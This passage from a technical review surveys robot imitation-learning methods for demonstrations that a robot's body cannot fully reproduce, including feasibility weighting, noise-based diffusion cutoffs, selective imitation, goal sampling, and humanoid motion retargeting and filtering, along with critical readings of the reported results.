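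The new score has the highest return in every row, and its advantage is largest where unsuitable demonstrations far outnumber the rest. In the equal mixtures for Hopper and HalfCheetah, its lead over unscored imitation is smaller than the variation between runs. On Walker2d, with the proportions used in the main experiment, the inverse dynamics score raised the return from 318 to 1,688, so Qiu and colleagues' statement that the earlier scores did worse than no score on all three bodies needs qualifying.

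Training the inverse dynamics model on an imitation policy's movements instead of random motion raised the return from −327 to 1,273 in the last row, but lowered it from 908 to 714 for Hopper with the 1:1:25:25 mixture.

Further tests used a simulated robot arm with disabled joints and a car driving between obstacles. The cluster discriminators did best in both. In the driving task, scoring without clustering did worse than the full method but better than no scoring, so scoring and clustering both contributed.

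### Updating the score during training

Takebayashi and colleagues update the score throughout a single training run instead of fixing it beforehand. Their method, EF-GAIfO, builds on GAIfO, a form of adversarial imitation that learns from state-only demonstrations.

EF-GAIfO adds a reconstruction model, a neural network that compresses a step into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. The model trains only on the learner's own steps, so it should rebuild familiar steps well and unfamiliar ones badly. For each state variable, the method takes the larger of the squared errors in the step's two states. Averaging these over all the variables gives the reconstruction error *e*, and two thresholds turn it into a weight:

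f_w = (τ_high − e) / (τ_high − τ_low), clipped to lie between 0 and 1

With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, errors of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.8 give weights of 1, 0.5 and 0. If the thresholds later rise to 0.3 and 1.3, the same errors give 1, 1 and 0.5. Takebayashi and colleagues set the thresholds from percentiles of the errors on demonstrated steps and gradually increase the percentile during training. A demonstrated step can therefore gain weight because the learner now makes similar steps or because the thresholds have risen.

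The discriminator, whose output D is this time the probability that a step came from a demonstration, trains to maximize

E_demo[ f_w log D ] + E_learner[ log(1 − D) ]

The policy's reward is −log(1 − D). With a perfect discriminator, this equals log(1 + f_w p_d / p_l), so lowering a step's weight has the same effect on the reward as making that step rarer in the demonstrations. If the learner and the demonstrators make a step equally often, the reward is 0.69 at a weight of 1 and 0.10 at a weight of 0.1.

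The learner collects this reward only on steps it makes, so with a perfect discriminator an impossible step would do no harm, whatever its weight. But real discriminators generalize, so a high output for an impossible step tends to raise the output for similar steps that are possible. A wheeled robot might then earn reward for pressing against the bottom stair. Lowering the weight of the impossible step reduces this effect.

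### Results for a moving point and a four-legged robot

In the simplest test, a point moved across a plane to a goal 8 meters away. Exceeding a speed limit ended the attempt, so the researchers knew exactly which demonstrations were feasible. In the mixed-speed test, ten slow demonstrations and ten infeasibly fast ones followed nearly the same path. The mixed-path test had ten demonstrations of each of five paths, only two of which were feasible. The comparison methods were plain GAIfO and WGAIfO, which learns weights originally meant to identify poor-quality demonstrations. Each method had 20 training runs with different random seeds, and each resulting policy made ten attempts. The table shows mean success rates and standard deviations across runs.

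| Test | EF-GAIfO | WGAIfO | GAIfO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed speeds | 90% ± 30 | 20% ± 44.7 | 15% ± 35.7 |
| Mixed paths | 100% ± 0 | 20% ± 41.0 | 50% ± 50.0 |

The spreads are large because training runs tended to succeed completely or fail completely. If 18 policies always reach the goal and 2 never do, for example, the mean is 90% and the standard deviation is 30 points. If each run is counted as a complete success or failure, EF-GAIfO succeeded in 18 runs and plain GAIfO in 3 with mixed speeds, and in 20 and 10 with mixed paths. Differences that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. Even with EF-GAIfO, a training run can occasionally fail completely.

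The table's standard deviation of 44.7 points for WGAIfO with mixed speeds can't be right as described. With 20 runs and a mean of 20%, the standard deviation can't exceed about 41 points. Five runs with one success would give 44.7.

In the harder test, a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with a gripper, had to walk to an object and pick it up. People recorded 30 demonstrations with a handheld device, deliberately including fast reaches and steep tilts that the robot might not manage. The robot already had a controller for walking, so it only had to learn higher-level commands such as speed, body pitch and when to close the gripper. In simulation, with objects at random positions, EF-GAIfO succeeded in an average of 86% of trials over five training runs, compared with 35% for GAIfO and 26% for WGAIfO.

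On the real robot, EF-GAIfO succeeded in 30 of 40 trials, while each of the other methods succeeded in 6 of 40. WGAIfO's policy often tilted the gripper so far that it hit the ground and couldn't close, the kind of error a feasibility score should prevent. These results are good evidence that weighting helped on this task. Takebayashi and colleagues did not test the f-MDP, the inverse dynamics score or the cluster discriminators, so the results don't show that learning from experience is better than having the robot follow the demonstrations.

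### When familiarity misleads

Reconstruction error is an imperfect measure of familiarity. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved that linear reconstruction models can perfectly rebuild some inputs arbitrarily far from the training data. They found similar failures in experiments with nonlinear networks. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, also describe the opposite failure, in which a model with too little capacity discards legitimate variation and then rebuilds normal inputs badly.

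A small example can show both failures. Suppose a robot has always moved exactly 1 meter per step in the first 5 meters of a corridor. Its steps are pairs of positions (x, x + 1), which a linear model can compress into one number and rebuild perfectly. The model will also rebuild (9, 10) perfectly, even if a locked door at 6 meters keeps the robot from ever getting there. It rebuilds the slower step (2, 2.5) as (1.75, 2.75), so an easy movement looks unfamiliar. Takebayashi and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, a more elaborate model whose errors may behave differently. They acknowledge that their score mainly captures the limits of the body, and that terrain and obstacles can also make a step infeasible.

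### "Not yet" and "never"

Even a perfect measure of familiarity cannot distinguish what the learner has not tried from what it cannot do. A legged robot that has never tried stairs and a wheeled robot that can never climb them both have no experience of climbing, so a demonstrated climb is equally unfamiliar to both. Giving the climb a low weight can be self-fulfilling, because it reduces the legged robot's reward for approaching the climb and makes the robot less likely to discover that it can do it.

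The loosening thresholds in EF-GAIfO are a partial answer. They give some weight to steps just outside the learner's experience. Imitating those steps widens that experience, so steps a little further out become familiar. This works well if the feasible steps form a gradual sequence. For example, a robot that walks at 1 meter per second can learn from a demonstration at 1.2, after which 1.4 is no longer much faster than what it has experienced. The approach works less well for climbing a stair or doing a backflip, where half the movement may end in a fall.

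Setting thresholds by percentile also requires a guess about how much of the data is feasible. If the upper threshold is the 80th percentile of the errors, 80% of the demonstrated steps get some weight, regardless of what the robot can do. In the mixed-path test, only 20 of the 50 demonstrations were feasible, so about half of the steps admitted at that level would be infeasible even if the errors ranked every step correctly. EF-GAIfO becomes plain GAIfO if the thresholds rise far enough to give every step full weight, but feasible demonstrations stay excluded if the thresholds stop rising too early.

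The measured weights show some of this leakage:

| Test | Training iteration | Feasible steps | Infeasible steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed speeds | 100 | 0.142 | 0.016 |
| Mixed speeds | 3,000 | 0.924 | 0.141 |
| Mixed paths | 100 | 0.152 | 0.0035 |
| Mixed paths | 3,000 | 0.721 | 0.0707 |

Takebayashi and colleagues conclude that the score gets better at separating feasible from infeasible steps. The difference between the weights does grow, but their ratio falls from 9 to 7 with mixed speeds and from 43 to 10 with mixed paths. If all the demonstrations were equally long, infeasible ones would hold about 13% of the total weight at the end of either test, which was evidently tolerable here. WGAIfO gave infeasible steps almost no weight by the end and still usually failed, so suppressing them is not enough. The experiments did not test fixed thresholds or a faster schedule, so it is unclear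 how much of the benefit came from the loosening.

The cluster discriminators have a different form of the same problem. Each cluster's policy earns full reward for imitating every demonstration in the cluster, so a low score usually means that the learner tried a step and failed, which is better evidence than a low score for a step it never tried. But the scores are then fixed, so a step that the policy would have mastered with more training keeps its low score.

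Failure after a serious attempt can be misleading too. In *KungfuAthleteBot*, Lei, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to copy martial artists from video. A common training method restarts practice wherever the robot's errors are largest. For a backflip, this kept returning the robot to what they call "infeasible aerial poses it cannot yet realise", a phrase that conflates what the robot cannot do with what it has not yet learned. Restarting from calmer moments before and after the jump worked better. On a sideways flip, training with strict accuracy requirements from the start got stuck at a reward of 7.8, while starting with looser ones reached 54.6. A feasibility score based on the stuck policy would have ruled out a flip that the same robot could learn.

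No amount of practice can prove that a movement is impossible, but a designer can decide how much to allow before giving up. In *X-WBC*, Zhang, Gu and Zhang (2026) train one controller for nine humanoid robots and divide the recorded motions into one-second segments. Segments that often cause failures get more practice, up to a limit. The system removes a segment only after at least 96 attempts with a failure rate of 98%, and other conditions delay removal early in training. Unlike a low feasibility weight, this rule gives a difficult movement extra practice before excluding it.

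The robot in *To Follow or not to Follow* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2019) also learns from its own attempts. It picks a demonstrated state, tries to reach it and gradually learns which states to avoid. At first it reaches almost none of the states it picks, so it also trains on states it reached by accident, as if those had been its goals.

Changes in a learner's success rate may be more informative than the rate itself. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) estimates an agent's chance of success at each goal now and at an earlier point in training, and favors goals where the two differ. A movement whose success rate has risen from 2% to 8% deserves more practice than one that has stayed at 2%. However, a flat success rate doesn't prove that a movement is impossible, since the learner may first need another skill. Gaven and colleagues tested this method on language-model agents in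 a text-based world, not on robots with demonstrations to filter.

### What each score needs

The four scores differ mainly in the practice they require and in whether they score steps or whole demonstrations.

| Score | Practice before the final imitation | Models to train for the score | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse dynamics | Random motion, then a replay of each demonstration | Inverse dynamics model | Whole demonstrations |
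| f-MDP | Reinforcement learning on following the demonstrations | Practice policy | Whole demonstrations |
| Cluster discriminators | Adversarial imitation in every cluster | Sequence network, plus a policy and discriminator per cluster | Steps |
| EF-GAIfO | None | Reconstruction model | Steps |

None of these methods needs the learner's equations of motion, but all of them need the learner to act and observe the results. Following a demonstration also requires putting the learner in the demonstration's first state, which is easy in a simulator but may be awkward in a laboratory. EF-GAIfO avoids this step, and its score needs no practice beyond the imitation itself, so it could in principle do without a simulator. Takebayashi and colleagues still trained the Go2 in simulation, because a robot learning by trial and error falls over a lot. Qiu and colleagues raise a similar safety concern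 about their method, which involves two rounds of trial and error.

A learner using experience-based scores can judge each step separately because, unlike in the method of Cao and colleagues, early mistakes don't carry over to later steps. It can give a high weight to the feasible part of a demonstration and a low weight to the rest. If a demonstrator walks across a room for 60 steps and then climbs a staircase, a wheeled learner can use the walk and largely ignore the climb.

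However, like the one-step f-MDP, these scores may give a high weight to steps along a flat corridor at the top of the stairs, even though the wheeled robot can't get up there. This is especially likely if the recorded state includes the robot's speed but not its location.

Takahashi and colleagues combine the two levels, but they predict feasibility with a dynamics model instead of comparing steps with experience. They drop each step whose predicted feasibility is below a threshold, and drop the whole demonstration if too many such steps occur in a row. A short infeasible stretch therefore removes only a few steps, but a long climb removes the whole demonstration, including the staircase, the unreachable corridor, and the 60 steps across the room that the wheeled robot could have copied.

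## Using part of a demonstration the learner cannot fully copy

Several methods keep the useful part of a demonstration, which may include the gist of a movement the learner cannot make, rather than giving the whole trajectory one score. Some assume that the demonstrator and learner share the coarse path of the movement, others some of the states along the way, and others the effect on the objects.

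### What noise removes from a movement

*X-DIFFUSION* (Pace, Dan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the coarse path of a human demonstration. In one example, a person picks up a plate by sliding their fingers underneath it, while a robot with a two-fingered gripper does better by pushing it. The finger movements are useless to the robot, but the recording still shows which object to move and where.

Their method changes how a diffusion policy trains. A diffusion policy is a form of behavior cloning that produces short sequences of actions by removing noise. In training, the program takes a recorded sequence A⁰ and adds random noise Z to it:

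Aᵏ = A⁰ + σₖZ

A neural network then learns to recover A⁰ from the noisy version and the robot's current observations. The noise level σₖ rises from 0 at step 0 until it drowns out the recording at step K. To act, the robot starts from pure noise and gradually denoises it from step K to step 0.

Increasing noise hides small differences before large ones. Suppose a human hand and a robot gripper differ by a fixed distance in one coordinate, and a classifier must identify which one produced a noisy measurement. The table shows how often the best possible classifier would be right, where 50% is guessing.

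| Typical size of the noise | Hands 2 cm apart | Hands 40 cm apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 84% | 100% |
| 10 cm | 54% | 98% |
| 100 cm | 50% | 58% |

With 10 cm of noise, a small difference in grip has almost disappeared, but it is still obvious which side of the table the hand is on.

*Ambient Diffusion Policy* (Wei, Pfaff and colleagues, 2026) explains why this works for whole movements. In Open X-Embodiment, a collection of 2.4 million recordings from many robots, slow and sweeping components hold most of a movement's energy. The noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it swamps the quick, fine components first. A diffusion policy therefore learns the general plan at high noise and the details at low noise. The paper also proves, for a simplified Gaussian model, that strong enough noise makes two sets of movements hard to tell apart if they agree in their slow components. As the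 noise level σ rises, the bound on the remaining difference shrinks as 1/σ², compared with 1/σ for arbitrary distributions.

An experiment in a simulated maze tested this division of labor with 50 smooth demonstrations and 5,000 jittery ones. A policy trained on only the smooth ones reached the goal 57.5% of the time. A second policy trained on only the jittery demonstrations at noise levels above a threshold and only the smooth ones below it. It reached the goal 99% of the time and moved as smoothly as the first, so it had evidently learned the routes from the jittery data without learning the jitter.

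### A separate cutoff for each human action

X-Diffusion converts each human hand movement into matching gripper positions, orientations and openings. It then trains a classifier on noisy action sequences from both human and robot recordings. The classifier receives the noise step *k*, the noisy sequence and the current state *s*, and outputs the probability *c* that the sequence came from the robot. There are far more human recordings than robot ones, so training draws equally from both to keep the classifier from favoring the "human" label.

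For each human action sequence, the cutoff k* is the first step at which the classifier thinks a robot source at least as likely as a human one:

k*(A) = min{ k : c(k, Aᵏ, s) ≥ 0.5 }

The policy then minimizes

E_robot[ ℓ(k, A) ] + E_human[ 1{k ≥ k*(A)} ℓ(k, A) ]

Here ℓ is the error in removing the noise, and the indicator 1{·} equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Robot actions count at every noise level, but each human action counts only from its own k* upward. With 100 steps, a top-down grasp that the gripper could also make might have a k* of 10 and contribute to almost all of them. A sideways grasp that the gripper can't make might have a k* of 80 and provide only rough guidance about where to go.

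One noisy copy can pass the test by chance, which would set k* too low. This happens 16% of the time when the hands are 2 cm apart and the noise is 1 cm. Wei and colleagues use a similar classifier but average its output over many noisy actions.

Unlike the experience-based scores, X-Diffusion needs no trial and error, but it needs some robot demonstrations of the task. Its classifier measures resemblance to those demonstrations rather than feasibility, so if they all approach a mug from the right, a human approach from the left may get a high k* even though the robot could copy it easily.

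### How much the human recordings helped

Pace and colleagues collected 5 robot and 100 human demonstrations for each of five tasks, such as closing a drawer and hanging a mug on a rack. They tested each method 10 times per task on a real seven-joint arm. X-Diffusion did best on all five tasks, with an average gain of 16% over the alternatives. If the 16% is in percentage points, it equals 8 more successes in 50 trials. A difference of that size, such as 38 successes against 30, has a p-value of about 0.1, so the consistent lead across tasks is better evidence than the average.

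Two of three earlier methods that also used human data did little better than training on the five robot demonstrations alone, and the third did worse. Some of the robots trained with these methods tried to grasp plates and pans from the side, as people had done.

The researchers also filtered the data by hand, replaying every human demonstration on the robot and discarding the failures, which removed about half of them. Training on the remaining demonstrations worked better than training on all of them, but X-Diffusion, which discarded none, did better still on every task.

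This result may mean that X-Diffusion learned something from the infeasible half, or that it gained by ignoring the fine detail of the feasible half, since nearly all the human demonstrations differed somewhat from what the robot should do. A policy trained with the noise cutoffs on the feasible half alone would help to separate these explanations, but the comparison did not include one.

Setting a separate cutoff for each recording seems worthwhile. When Wei and colleagues combined simulated and target-environment demonstrations of pushing a block, one cutoff for all the simulated data gave 87% success, while individual cutoffs gave 93.5%, over 200 trials each.

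### When the coarse path is the part that differs

Suppose a person moves a heavy pot across a table by lifting it over a row of jars, but the robot is too weak to lift the pot and has to slide it around them. X-Diffusion would use the human recordings to teach the coarse path, but that path is misleading here because the robot has to take a different one. A good classifier can distinguish the two paths until the noise is very strong, so the human data would do little harm or good.

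Wei and colleagues tested demonstrations with the right fine movements but the wrong plan. A robot had to sort red and blue blocks into two bins, and its training data included 50 correct demonstrations and 200 that put every block in the wrong bin. Mixing all the data gave 23% success, and using only the correct demonstrations gave 61%. Admitting the wrong demonstrations only at *low* noise gave 93%, because the robot learned how to grasp from them without learning where to put the blocks. X-Diffusion can't use demonstrations this way because it admits human actions only above a cutoff noise level.

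*DUO Policy* (Jia, Yin and colleagues, 2026) divides the task by situation instead of by noise level. A centimeter of error is harmless while an arm crosses empty space but ruins the insertion of a coffee pod, so the method trains one policy on human videos for the approach and another on robot data for the precise work. An operator watches the policy trained on human videos and takes over when it is about to fail. Those takeovers supply the robot data and also train a switch between the two policies.

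Real-robot experiments compared this approach with a policy trained on robot data alone and one trained on a mixture, with equal data-collection time for each. The candy results are counted by individual bag.

| Task | DUO Policy | Robot data only | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a desk | 17/20 | 9/20 | 0/20 |
| Sorting candy | 72/80 | 28/80 | 47/80 |
| Making coffee | 14/20 | 2/20 | 2/20 |

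Mixing in human data helped with the candy task, where the bags lay in many different positions, but badly hurt performance on the desk task, which required precise placement. This is consistent with human data being useful mainly for covering the workspace.

A simulated coffee task isolated the effect of switching between two policies, using imprecise data from a different robot arm in place of human videos. The policy trained on the other arm's data never completed the task by itself. The policy for precise work succeeded 33% of the time when the coffee machine was in unfamiliar positions, and switching between the two raised this to 79%. The approach would fail if the difference between the bodies mattered most while moving through empty space, for example if a person reached the machine through a gap too narrow for the robot's arm.

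### Skipping to a state the learner can reach

A wheeled robot that can't climb a staircase might still reach the corridor at the top by another route. Lee and colleagues use the term selective imitation for following the demonstrated states a robot can reach and skipping the others. A high-level policy picks each goal from the next five demonstrated states, and a low-level policy tries to reach it. The high-level policy earns one point and picks again if the goal is reached, but earns nothing if it isn't, and the attempt ends. Skipping a state gives up a point, so the robot has a reason to skip only the states it can't reach.

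Suppose a demonstration has ten states and the learner cannot reach states 4 to 6. Following the demonstration in order earns 3 points, while jumping from state 3 to state 7 earns 7 points. If the learner picks its next target from a window of the next five states, it can skip at most four. When Lee and colleagues shortened an arm's reach so that it had to skip five to nine states, they widened the window to ten. The arm still learned the task but needed more exploration.

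The comparison between states relies mainly on the object's position. In simulation, getting a block within 2 cm of its demonstrated position counts as reaching the state, whatever the arm looks like. Success in the table below means reaching the demonstration's last state.

| Task | Every state in order | Random skipping | Learned skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block past an obstacle | 0% | 13% | 70% |
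| Moving a block, with a shorter reach | 0% | 23% | 95% |
| Assembling furniture | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| Pushing a real block past an obstacle | Not tested | 10% | 25% |

The demonstrations deliberately included states the learner could not reach, so following every state was bound to fail. Random skipping is a more informative comparison, and learned skipping did far better than it in simulation. On the real robot, learned skipping succeeded 5 times and random skipping 2 times in 20 trials, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

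Aiming further ahead also kept the robot from learning a shortcut. The second state of one demonstration showed a block slightly above the table. A robot that followed the states in order learned to press the block into the table until it popped up, which matched the state but was useless for lifting the block.

Selective imitation assumes that the learner doesn't need anything that happened in the skipped states. Suppose a person dips a brush into a narrow jar of paint and then paints a board. A robot whose gripper doesn't fit into the jar could skip the dip and match every later brush position with a dry brush. If the state also included the paint, the robot could not reach any of the later states, so it would at least detect the problem.

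### Choosing goals at the edge of current ability

Some of the states that selective imitation learns to skip may only need more practice. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (Duan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents Cago, a method that concentrates practice on such states. Cago counts how often the learner has come close to each state in a demonstration. It treats the furthest state with enough visits, usually 100 or 200, as the limit of the learner's current ability. It then picks a random goal within 10% of the demonstration's length on either side of that limit. If the demonstration has 100 states and the limit is state 40, the goal falls between states 30 and 50. After the learner reaches the goal or runs out of time, a behavior-cloned policy takes over and explores from there.

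In simulation, Cago succeeded 99% of the time at pushing a bottle with a stick, 80% at a disassembly task and 82% at turning a pen in a robotic hand. The learning system it is built on, which always aimed for the demonstration's last state, succeeded 68%, 2% and 52% of the time. The exploring policy explains part of this gain, but aiming for the last state still did much worse than Cago when that policy was included.

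Cago also works with clumsy demonstrations, because it uses them mainly as a list of possible goals. When the researchers replaced about a fifth of the demonstrator's actions with random ones, success at disassembly rose from 80% to 96%, perhaps because the detours let the learner see more of the surroundings.

None of these experiments involved a demonstrator with a different body, so they show that Cago works when the learner lacks skill but don't test whether it works when the learner has physical limits. Its exploring policy also needs the demonstrator's actions, which a learner with a different body might not be able to use.

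Cago depends on the learner eventually reaching the demonstrated states, or at least getting past any gap. If states 41 to 60 were permanently out of reach, it would keep drawing goals from states 30 to 50, almost half of them unreachable. Duan and colleagues expect repeated failure to shift the goals toward easier states. But the visit counts never fall, so the range would stay where it was unless exploration happened to carry the learner across the gap.

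### Finding another way to the same effect

In some tasks, the learner can match the result but almost none of the movement. Two hands can fold a cloth in a single motion, but one gripper has to move the corners one at a time, so the cloth passes through shapes that never appear in the demonstration. *Learning Robot Manipulation from Cross-Morphology Demonstration* (Salhotra, Liu and Sukhatme, 2023) addresses this problem with a method called MAIL, short for "morphological adaptation in imitation learning".

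MAIL searches for actions of the learner's own body that leave the objects as the demonstrator left them:

minimize ‖s_goal − s_H‖² over the actions a₀, …, a_{H−1}

Here s_goal is the final state of the objects in the demonstration, and s_H is their state after the learner's *H* actions. The search tries many action sequences and concentrates on those that work best. Accurate cloth simulation is too slow for this search, so it uses a neural network, trained on random movements, that predicts where the cloth will go and runs about 50 times faster. An accurate simulator then replays the chosen actions so that the resulting demonstrations show what would really happen. The robot learns from these converted demonstrations and from its own trial and error, using a measure of task performance as its reward.

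Salhotra and colleagues tested MAIL on folding a cloth and hanging one over a plank. The demonstrations used two grippers, but the learner had only one. MAIL outperformed all six alternatives on both tasks, by up to 24%. A method that used no demonstrations came within 11% on folding, the easier task, so converting the demonstrations mattered more for hanging. A real robot achieved about 80% performance on both tasks over ten trials.

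The conversion seems to contribute. Two other imitation methods did badly with the two-gripper demonstrations but much better with one-gripper demonstrations, even when those were poor. The reward matters too. The robot learned to straighten the cloth after hanging it, which the demonstrators had never done.

MAIL does not need to match every intermediate state. A single gripper cannot move two boxes at once, but it can leave both in the right places. The learner must still be able to achieve the final effect. Salhotra and colleagues give the example of a flimsy bag with two handles, which may need two grippers to hold it open.

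The recorded effect must also include everything that matters. Suppose a person uses both hands to carry a full pot of soup from the stove to the table. A robot with one gripper might drag the pot to the same spot by one handle and spill half the soup. If the recorded effect includes only the pot's position, the robot's result will match the person's perfectly despite the spill.

### Keeping a detour along with the path

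A learner that keeps part of a demonstration can also keep a needless detour. If a legged robot learned from the seven-step ramp demonstration, X-Diffusion would keep the ramp because it is the coarse path. Selective imitation would also favor the ramp, which earns up to seven points, over going straight to the door by the stairs, which earns one. Cago would set goals along the ramp, but the robot might find the stairs once its goal was the door, because Cago rewards reaching a goal in fewer steps.

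MAIL's search compares only the final states, so it would accept either route. It would favor the stairs only if the engineer added a penalty for time.

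## Preparing human movement for robots: conversion, filtering and live feedback

When a humanoid robot learns to dance, the movement itself is the task, so the robot has to take account of how the demonstrator moved, which a robot folding a cloth can ignore. The data usually come from people recorded without a robot present, in a motion-capture studio, in front of a camera or holding a copy of the robot's gripper. Before policy learning begins, engineers deal with much of the mismatch between bodies by converting the movement to the robot's skeleton and removing or repairing what the robot can't follow. Some systems also warn people during the recording.

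### Fitting a human pose to a robot

Retargeting is the conversion of a recorded movement to another skeleton. Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025), in *Retargeting Matters*, introduced GMR, a method that several later projects use. An engineer first pairs parts of the human body with parts of the robot, such as hands with hands and feet with feet. GMR then scales the movement, with a separate factor for each part because the two bodies have different proportions. The target position for part *b* is

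target_b = (h / h_ref) · [ s_b (p_b − p_pelvis) + s_pelvis p_pelvis ]

Here *p* is a position in the recording, *h* is the person's height, and h_ref is the height for which the engineer chose the factors *s*. If the person has that height and the factors are 0.8 for the hands and 0.7 for the pelvis, a hand 50 cm in front of the pelvis moves to 40 cm in front of it, and a walk of 1 meter shrinks to 70 cm.

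The program then searches for the joint angles and pelvis pose that bring the robot's parts closest to their targets:

minimize Σ w_R (orientation error)² + Σ w_p (position error)², with every joint inside its range

The weights *w* set how much each part matters. GMR solves this problem one frame at a time, starting from the pose it found for the previous frame.

He, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human-to-Humanoid Real-Time Whole-Body Teleoperation*, instead match the proportions by reshaping a digital human body until 12 of its joints line up with the robot's. They then apply the recorded movement to the reshaped body. Their robot's feet stand far apart at rest, and without the reshaping its toes turned inward and it became unstable.

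### What a good match leaves out

The error formula contains no masses, forces or motor limits, so a conversion can match the person's movement closely and still put the robot's weight where its feet can't support it, or require more torque than its motors can produce.

It can also break speed limits, because the formula checks each pose separately. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Tracking Easy*, traced one such failure in GMR's conversion of a simple arm raise. The shoulder joint reached the end of its range, and the solver kept it there from 0.4 to 0.8 seconds into the clip while the person's arm kept moving. The shoulder then turned by about 1.5 radians (86 degrees) in 0.2 seconds. A motor would have to turn at 7.5 radians per second to follow, even though every pose was within the joint's range.

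Many conversions also push the robot through the floor. *OmniTrack* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) measured ground penetration at 20.3% in one converted motion library and 67.7% in another.

Araújo and colleagues tested how much such faults matter by training a separate policy for each of 21 motions and each of four conversions. On 14 of the motions, the robot succeeded at least 98% of the time with every conversion. On the other seven, success depended heavily on the conversion. One method converted two long dances into motions in which the robot's body sank into the floor, by 60 cm in one case. With these versions, the robot finished neither dance in 100 simulated attempts. With the other three conversions, it succeeded at least 99% of the time.

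A robot may therefore fail to track a clip because of a bad conversion, even if the dance is well within its abilities. It can also fail because of an awkward start. One turning motion succeeded in 14% of attempts when started from its first frame and in all attempts when started 49 frames later.

### Removing the clips a simulated robot cannot track

Much of the filtering in later work follows the approach used in Human to Humanoid, a system by He and colleagues. They started with about 13,000 clips from AMASS, a library of some 40 hours of motion capture. After retargeting the clips and applying a few simple rules, such as removing clips of people sitting on the ground, they had about 10,000 left.

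He and colleagues then trained one simulated robot to imitate all 10,000 clips. It received information that a real robot lacks, such as the exact velocity of every body part, and it practiced without the random disturbances that prepare a policy for the real world. A clip failed if, at any moment, the robot's body parts were on average more than 0.5 meters from their targets. About 8,500 clips passed. The researchers treat the simulated robot's performance as an upper bound on what a real controller could track, so they regard the failed clips as implausible for their robot.

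A controller with realistic sensors succeeded on 72.5% of all 10,000 clips when trained only on those that passed the filter, a modest gain over the 67.9% it achieved when trained on all of them. Training on a random tenth of the cleaned clips gave only 61.3%, so the harm from discarding too many good clips could easily outweigh the benefit of filtering.

The upper bound is also questionable, because it depends on what one policy managed to learn. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *PHUMA*, warn that such filters may reject feasible motions that are unlike the tracker's training data. Cartwheels were one movement that He and colleagues said could be infeasible for a humanoid. Two years later, Li and colleagues had a Unitree G1 doing cartwheels and flips. The claim may have been right for the robot that He and colleagues used, the Unitree H1, but a library cleaned for the H1 could have been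 missing movements that the G1 can perform.

Some later systems rely less on the tracker to decide which clips to keep. *FARM* (2025) flags clips that the tracker fails to follow, then has people inspect them and remove only those with obvious faults, such as floating or limbs passing through the body. *SCRIPT* (2026) applies simple rules to the original clips, then discards simulated replays that are too jerky or whose joints are off by an average of 15 cm or more.

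Other filters remove movements that depend on surroundings missing from the recording. A legged robot might be able to climb stairs, but the recording contains only the person, so the robot would have nothing to step on. *TWIST* (2025) uses over 15,000 clips but leaves out movements such as stair climbing. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) kept 8,123 of 11,451 AMASS motions after removing interactions with objects or stairs and conversions with large errors.

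### What filtering gains and costs

The largest measured gain comes from video. Lee, Kim and colleagues started with 231 hours of motion, much of it estimated from internet videos, and cut it into 4-second clips so that they could discard a bad stretch without losing the whole recording. They removed clips that were jittery or badly off balance, or whose feet did not touch the ground properly. They detected these problems directly from the motion, without a tracking policy. Training on the remaining 62 hours raised success on movements from new videos from 39.1% to 79.6%. Each of their four filters achieved most of this gain by itself.

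Filtering helps much less with studio recordings. In *LIMMT*, Guan, Qi and colleagues (2026) applied a physics filter to AMASS and trained two existing tracking systems ten times per setting. Average success rose from 94.2% to 95.4% in one system and from 82.5% to 84.3% in the other. With that many runs, the gains are probably real, but they are about as large as the ordinary variation between runs.

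The contrast suggests that filters help mostly by removing bad recordings, such as reconstructed videos in which a person appears to hover above the ground. They seem to help much less by removing movements that suit a human body better than a robot's.

Guan and colleagues also removed the worst 10% of clips by one measure at a time. Removing floating clips improved performance by 2.6 points and removing clips with sliding feet improved it by 1.0, but removing the clips that most exceeded the robot's joint speed limits lowered it by 2.8. A simulated robot can't exceed its own speed limits, so it presumably learned something useful from trying to follow those clips.

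Guan and colleagues ranked the clips by physical quality, trained on one tenth at a time, and found that the cleanest clips were not the most useful either. The best tenth gave 94.6% success and the worst gave 92.2%, while the tenth ranked 60% to 70% of the way down gave the highest rate, 96.3%. They suggest that perfect scores often go to cautious or static movements.

Variety mattered more than volume. A 3% subset of AMASS, chosen to be feasible, varied and energetic, gave 95.6% success, slightly above the full library, while a random 3% gave 83.8%. *EGM* (2025) likewise favors 674 hand-picked motions (4 hours) over 10,393 motions filtered by tracking error (27 hours), because large libraries contain dozens of nearly identical walks.

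Filtering is more important for a small subset. Without the physics filter, success with the chosen 3% fell to 91.1%. A program that selects for variety picks unusual clips, including broken ones.

### Repairing clips and keeping hard ones

Engineers can also repair a faulty clip. Li and colleagues have a simulated robot with realistic torque limits follow each clip as well as it can, then use the robot's recorded motion as the new reference. This removed all the measured floating and ground penetration but moderately changed the poses. *ReActor* (2026) does the retargeting itself inside the physics simulation.

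Zhao and colleagues use repaired clips to train a better converter. They group similar motions, train a tracking policy for each group, and record about 30,000 pairs of human and simulated robot movements. A neural network first trains on ordinary conversions, then learns from these pairs to convert human movement directly. The network reduced the share of frames in which the robot's parts collided with each other from 1.91% with GMR to 0.87%, and eliminated sudden joint jumps. Policies trained on its output tracked 82 of 92 sequences, compared with 74 with GMR, but this difference could be due to chance.

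A repaired motion reflects the weaknesses of the policy used to repair it. If the simulated robot reaches only half the height of the demonstrated jump, the half-height jump becomes the reference, and the repaired library contains no record of the original height.

In *OmniXtreme*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) keep the hard clips and change the training instead. They argue that when one policy learns many motions by trial and error, the motions interfere with each other, and the policy becomes conservative and fails on the hardest ones. They therefore train a separate expert for each motion, then train a single policy to copy all the experts. A last stage adds small corrections under realistic motor limits, including the loss of torque at high speed. The resulting policy performed flips and breakdancing on a real G1. A filter based on one shared tracker would tend to delete clips of such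 motions.

### Warning people while they record

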